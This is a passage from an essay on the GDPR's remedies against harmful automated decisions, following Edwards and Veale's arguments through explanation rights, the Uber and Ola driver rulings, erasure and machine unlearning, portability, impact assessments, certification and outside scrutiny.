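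This method avoids the fidelity problem because the program tests each altered record on the real model, but the advice may still be useless. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender would have approved them if they were 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, though the explanation could be valuable evidence in a discrimination claim. Górski argues that people need a legal justification for a decision as well as a technical account of it.

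Counterfactuals do not help in the example of the two groups of applicants. Each refusal letter already contains one, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves said that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski questioned the choice between individual rights and oversight of whole systems. In a 2018 review for Jotwell, she praised Edwards and Veale's account of the wider GDPR but criticised their "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency". The measures Edwards and Veale favoured rely heavily on companies assessing and certifying themselves. Kaminski warned that without public scrutiny, companies might come to control that process, or it might leave out the knowledge of civil society and outside experts. The following year, in *Binary Governance*, she argued that individual rights and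 system-wide oversight depend on each other.

Kaminski also thought that explanations matter for human dignity. A person may be owed reasons for a refusal even if the reasons don't change the outcome, just as a court gives reasons to the side that loses. Edwards and Veale mostly judged explanations as remedies, so their evidence has little bearing on this argument, though it is relevant to whether a right to reasons should be the main protection against harmful systems.

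### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on requests for information by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Few drivers took part. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists four in a case about dismissals by Uber, six in a second Uber case and three in the case against Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, the first four had lost their work when Uber accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The Ola drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", among other things.

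Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the drivers largely won. The court held that several practices counted as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts. Uber argued that its staff reviewed decisions, but according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found these reviews merely symbolic. The court also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining a decision. The drivers therefore overcame two obstacles that Edwards and Veale had expected to be serious, human involvement and trade secrets.

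The App Drivers & Couriers Union, to which the British drivers belonged, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported the litigation. The drivers had already been through a lower court in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported their complaint that this court made drivers prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. After the drivers won the appeal, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

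All this supports Edwards and Veale's view that a person acting alone can do little with the right, but it also suggests that the right can be useful when people act together. Information about how Uber matches drivers with passengers concerns far more people than the six who asked for it, and a union can compare the answers its members receive. In 2018 Edwards and Veale recognised that explanations might reveal more if many people requested them at once, but they thought such coordination unlikely without better legal and technical support. The drivers had a union and worked for the same companies, whereas people turned down by a bank usually don't know one another and would need some other organisation to bring them together. Edwards and Veale still wanted to keep the right, which they said "may be a good place to start".

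## The remedies Edwards and Veale proposed instead

Edwards and Veale looked for better remedies elsewhere in the GDPR. Two of these, erasure and data portability, are rights that people have to exercise themselves, like the right to an explanation. The others, for which Edwards and Veale had higher hopes, put duties on the organisations that build and use automated systems, or let outside bodies challenge them.

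### Erasing data and models

Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", lets people have data about themselves erased on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Edwards and Veale saw three ways to use this right against a machine-learning system. A person could ask the controller to delete its copy of her data, to remove the data's influence from a trained model, or to delete the whole model, arguing that the model is itself her personal data.

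The first request is simple for details she supplied, such as her age. In 2017 it was less clear whether she could erase what a company had observed about her, such as the links she clicked, or what it had inferred, such as a credit score. European regulators had advised that the right to portability does not cover inferences, and Edwards and Veale thought the same might logically apply to erasure. But the right to erasure in Article 17 covers data "concerning" a person, whereas portability covers only data she "provided". Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that Remember*, also point to the Court of Justice's ruling in *Nowak*, which held that personal data can be subjective as well as objective. Even so, a refused applicant gains little from erasing her score if the lender can recalculate it.

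The second request rarely changes how a model behaves. Developers want a model to learn patterns that many records share, because a model that relies on single records predicts new cases badly. Suppose the invented lender's training data include 500 similar borrowers, of whom 200 did not repay. The model estimates the risk for such people at 200/500, or 40%. If one of the 200 has her record erased and the lender retrains the model, the estimate becomes 199/499, or 39.9%. If 100 of them did this, the estimate would fall to 100/400, or 25%, and the model would underestimate the real risk. The woman whom the lender refused may have no record to withdraw, because the model learned from people who had already borrowed.

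Edwards and Veale considered group withdrawals of data. If a model linked fitness-tracker data to a rare disease, patients could withdraw their data together to remove that link from the model. They thought this would be extremely hard to organise and might force patients to reveal private information. A year later, Veale and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring, since people already coordinate through online petitions and crowdfunding.

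A controller that agrees to remove someone's data can retrain the model without those data, or try to alter the finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Retraining a small credit model takes little computing power. Retraining a large language model is infeasible, according to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), and current tests of unlearning cannot guarantee that the data are unrecoverable. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) warns that large language models can still reproduce names, addresses and medical notes after a developer has apparently removed them.

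Veale and colleagues described a possible legal basis for the third request, which sounds implausible to a lawyer because models are normally regarded as trade secrets. Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model. In model inversion, they combine the model with some known facts about a person to estimate other facts in that person's training record. In one experiment, researchers who had demographic information about patients recovered their genetic markers from a model for choosing drug doses. Membership inference reveals only whether someone's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, say, everyone in the data had been in hospital. A model open to such attacks resembles a dataset that has had the names removed but can still be linked to individuals by someone with extra information. The GDPR treats such datasets as personal data.

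If a model is personal data, people could ask who had received it, request its erasure or object to its use. Veale and colleagues thought it would probably be disproportionate to let each person in the training data veto the whole model. They also found it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw that many harmful models do not have. The usual defence against these attacks, differential privacy, makes a model behave almost identically with or without any one person's data, so withdrawing one person's data from a well-protected model would achieve almost nothing.

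The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted part of this reasoning in December 2024. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data or obtaining them through queries is insignificant. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. Such an order goes well beyond what one person's request could be expected to achieve, but the regulator decides whether to issue one. It also depends on unlawful processing, so it would not help someone harmed by a bad model that was trained lawfully.

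### Moving data to another service

Article 20 lets people obtain the data they have provided to a controller in a machine-readable format and transfer the data to another controller. Edwards and Veale imagined people using this right to choose who profiles them, and how. The loan applicant could take her payment history from her bank to a lender whose model she preferred, perhaps because an independent body had certified it. People could also keep their data in a personal store and limit what companies saw.

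Edwards and Veale doubted that many people would use data portability to switch to a company whose model they preferred. Consumers seldom switch bank or energy supplier even to save money, and comparing models is harder than comparing prices. A defendant cannot choose which risk score a court uses. The right to portability also excludes inferred data, so a bank customer could take her payment history with her, but not the score the bank had calculated from it.

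Article 20 applies to data processed with the person's consent or under a contract with them, although Edwards and Veale wrote that it applies only to data processed with consent. Including contracts brings in many bank, phone and platform accounts. The article does not cover data that a controller processes for its own legitimate interests, as credit agencies commonly do. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has also required the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time portability, including for data that people generate by using a service. This should make it easier to switch services, but people still need a service with a better model to switch to.

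### Data protection impact assessments

Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), without anyone having to request it, before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The article names three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The first resembles Article 22 but omits the word "solely", so it can include a model that only advises a loan officer. Draft guidance from European regulators listed further signs of risk, such as scoring people or combining datasets, and advised a DPIA where two or more were present. Edwards and Veale expected many machine-learning systems to need one.

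A DPIA must contain at least:

- a description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks

The regulators' guidance says these rights include freedom from discrimination. A lender could therefore use a DPIA to compare refusal rates between groups, which no applicant can do from their own refusal letter. The controller must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate".

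Under Article 36, the controller must consult the data protection authority if the DPIA indicates a high risk and the controller has found no measures that sufficiently reduce it (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*). The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can also ban the processing. In 2017 Edwards and Veale called this "potentially a very effective method to tame unfair ML systems". In 2018 they were more cautious, expecting consultation only for very new technologies or for familiar ones in a new setting. They wrote that DPIAs were a way to refine systems and hold their operators to account, and were "not intended as a tool to stop processing".

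The power to ban exists, but the later view is probably closer to what happens, because the controller judges how much risk remains. A company can go ahead without asking if it considers its own safeguards sufficient, whereas reporting a high remaining risk could lead to delay and perhaps a ban.

In their 2017 paper, Edwards and Veale also mentioned fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Article 83 sets a lower maximum of €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to carry out a DPIA or consult the authority. The 4% maximum applies to violations of individual rights, including the right of access, and to disobeying an authority's order, such as a ban. A company therefore risks a larger fine for refusing someone an explanation than for failing to assess the system.

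### How assessments work in practice

Edwards and Veale feared that DPIAs and similar measures might bring "formalistic bureaucratic overkill" and little real change. Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of privacy impact assessments, a broader category that includes DPIAs. They found only four quantitative studies and concluded that there was still too little evidence of whether the assessments work. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) reports that manuals and templates mainly help organisations demonstrate compliance, and do less to make them think about protecting data.

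The most detailed recent account is *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, for which Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Of the 21 who discussed consulting the people whose data were at stake, 11 said this rarely or never happened. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit standard for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Several said organisations began the work late, when the system was harder to change. An organisation can also avoid a full DPIA if staff answer the screening questions incorrectly. One interviewee warned that staff may say a project uses no personal data when it does.

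Nine interviewees said that DPIAs help to identify and reduce risks to people, and one said that they block an activity if the risks are too high. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and some participants worked outside Europe, so the proportions may not hold for DPIAs in general. But the participants work on such assessments for a living, and many of them shared the fear of box-ticking.

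Outsiders can rarely check for themselves, because the GDPR does not require controllers to publish DPIAs. Only five of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication said they published theirs. A person harmed by a system may not know an assessment exists, let alone whether it considered people like them.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had carried out an inadequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its use of facial recognition (*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*). The police had used cameras to scan the faces of people in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The case fell under the data protection rules for policing, which require an assessment similar to the GDPR's. A lower court had found the DPIA adequate, but the Court of Appeal held that the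 police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had wrongly assumed that the scheme respected the right to privacy, so it had not dealt with the risks created by that discretion.

The Court of Appeal therefore looked beyond the completed form to the reasoning in it. But its ruling came more than two years after the cameras first scanned Bridges, and depended on his willingness to sue and an organisation's willingness to help him. The finding on bias rested on a different law, which requires British public bodies to consider equality. The police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. Edwards and Veale had suggested in 2018 that public bodies combine the DPIA with an equality assessment.

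The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry one out for most kinds of high-risk AI system they use. The same duty applies to any organisation that uses such systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with recruitment software is exempt. The assessment must cover which groups the system may harm, how humans will oversee it and what to do if something goes wrong. The organisation then sends the results to a market surveillance authority, but does not have to wait for approval.

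This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU adopted the proposed postponement in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems used by public authorities. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the assessment, which industry had lobbied to remove or replace. However, the amended Article 27 lets organisations refer to their DPIA for anything it already covers. EDRi fears that some will do this instead of making a proper second assessment, although most DPIAs concentrate on data security. Five of the professionals interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues had already carried out a fundamental rights assessment. Another said that an organisation may find a risk in a system it has bought but be unable to make a more powerful supplier fix it.

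### Certification

Article 42 encourages voluntary certification, in which an accredited body or a regulator attests that data processing meets set criteria. Edwards and Veale suggested certifying the software, based on how developers built it or on tests of its results, such as error rates for different groups. They also suggested certifying the people who use it and the process they follow, for example whether staff who review refusals can explain and correct them. Standards could vary by sector, as environmental labels vary by crop. A scheme might also require developers to build in ways of explaining decisions, without waiting for courts to settle what Articles 15 and 22 require.

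Edwards and Veale worried mainly that certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify. A certifier that punishes its members may lose them to a more lenient competitor. They gave the example of TrustE, an American privacy seal that had overlooked major data breaches by its members or imposed only token sanctions. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TrustE had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised to make.

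American companies used such seals to show that they met the standards of Safe Harbor, an arrangement for receiving personal data from the EU. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. Edwards and Veale took its failure as a further warning about self-regulation. But the Court was concerned mainly with American government surveillance, so the ruling is weaker evidence about seals than TrustE's own record.

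The GDPR sets stricter rules for certification. Certifiers need accreditation, regulators must approve the criteria, and certificates last at most three years. A certificate does not excuse a company that breaks the law. But companies can still choose and pay their certifier. Luxembourg adopted the first national scheme only in 2022, four years after the GDPR began to apply, and the EDPB approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, that October. Both certify that processing complies with the GDPR, not that a model is accurate or fair.

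### Outside scrutiny

DPIAs and certificates spare individuals the work of investigating a system but, as Kaminski objected, leave much of it to the companies. They avoid the transparency fallacy only if somebody else has the time, money and expertise to check the results. The GDPR gives this role mainly to the data protection authorities, which Edwards and Veale described as "wildly underfunded". In the interviews by Wairimu and colleagues, seven of the 26 professionals complained of weak enforcement, and some said that authorities did not follow up on DPIAs. One wanted a binding deadline for consultations because staff shortages caused long delays. Article 36 already sets a deadline, but an authority can suspend it while waiting for information.

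Edwards and Veale hoped that campaign groups could help people enforce their rights. Article 80(1) lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on her behalf, but she still has to notice the problem and find a body willing to act. Article 80(2) allows member states to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. The bodies could then monitor a whole sector and challenge any problems they found. Edwards and Veale reported that Germany planned to allow this but that the British government was reluctant. In 2021 the British government decided against it.

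EU law has since filled part of this gap. In April 2022, in a case between Meta and a German consumer federation, the Court of Justice confirmed that national law may let such a body sue over data protection without a mandate or an identified victim. Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has required every member state to let approved organisations seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers, including for violations of the GDPR. Austria and Ireland approved noyb to bring such actions in late 2024. The directive covers consumers' claims against businesses, so it suits people refused loans better than job applicants, welfare claimants or people scanned by the police.

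An organisation that sues also needs evidence, and Edwards and Veale found no reported British case in which a court had ordered a party to disclose the source code of a decision-support system. They suspected that judges were wary of trade secrets, of exposing personal data in public court files, and of technology they did not understand. They proposed copying national statistics offices, which let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms, usually without a network connection. Libraries or archives could hold the models and data behind public-sector decisions in the same way, and perhaps later those of private companies.

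The EU has built something similar for the largest online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to request these companies' internal data to study risks to society, working in a secure environment if necessary. They could use this access to investigate adverts like those Sweeney found, but not credit scores like CK's.
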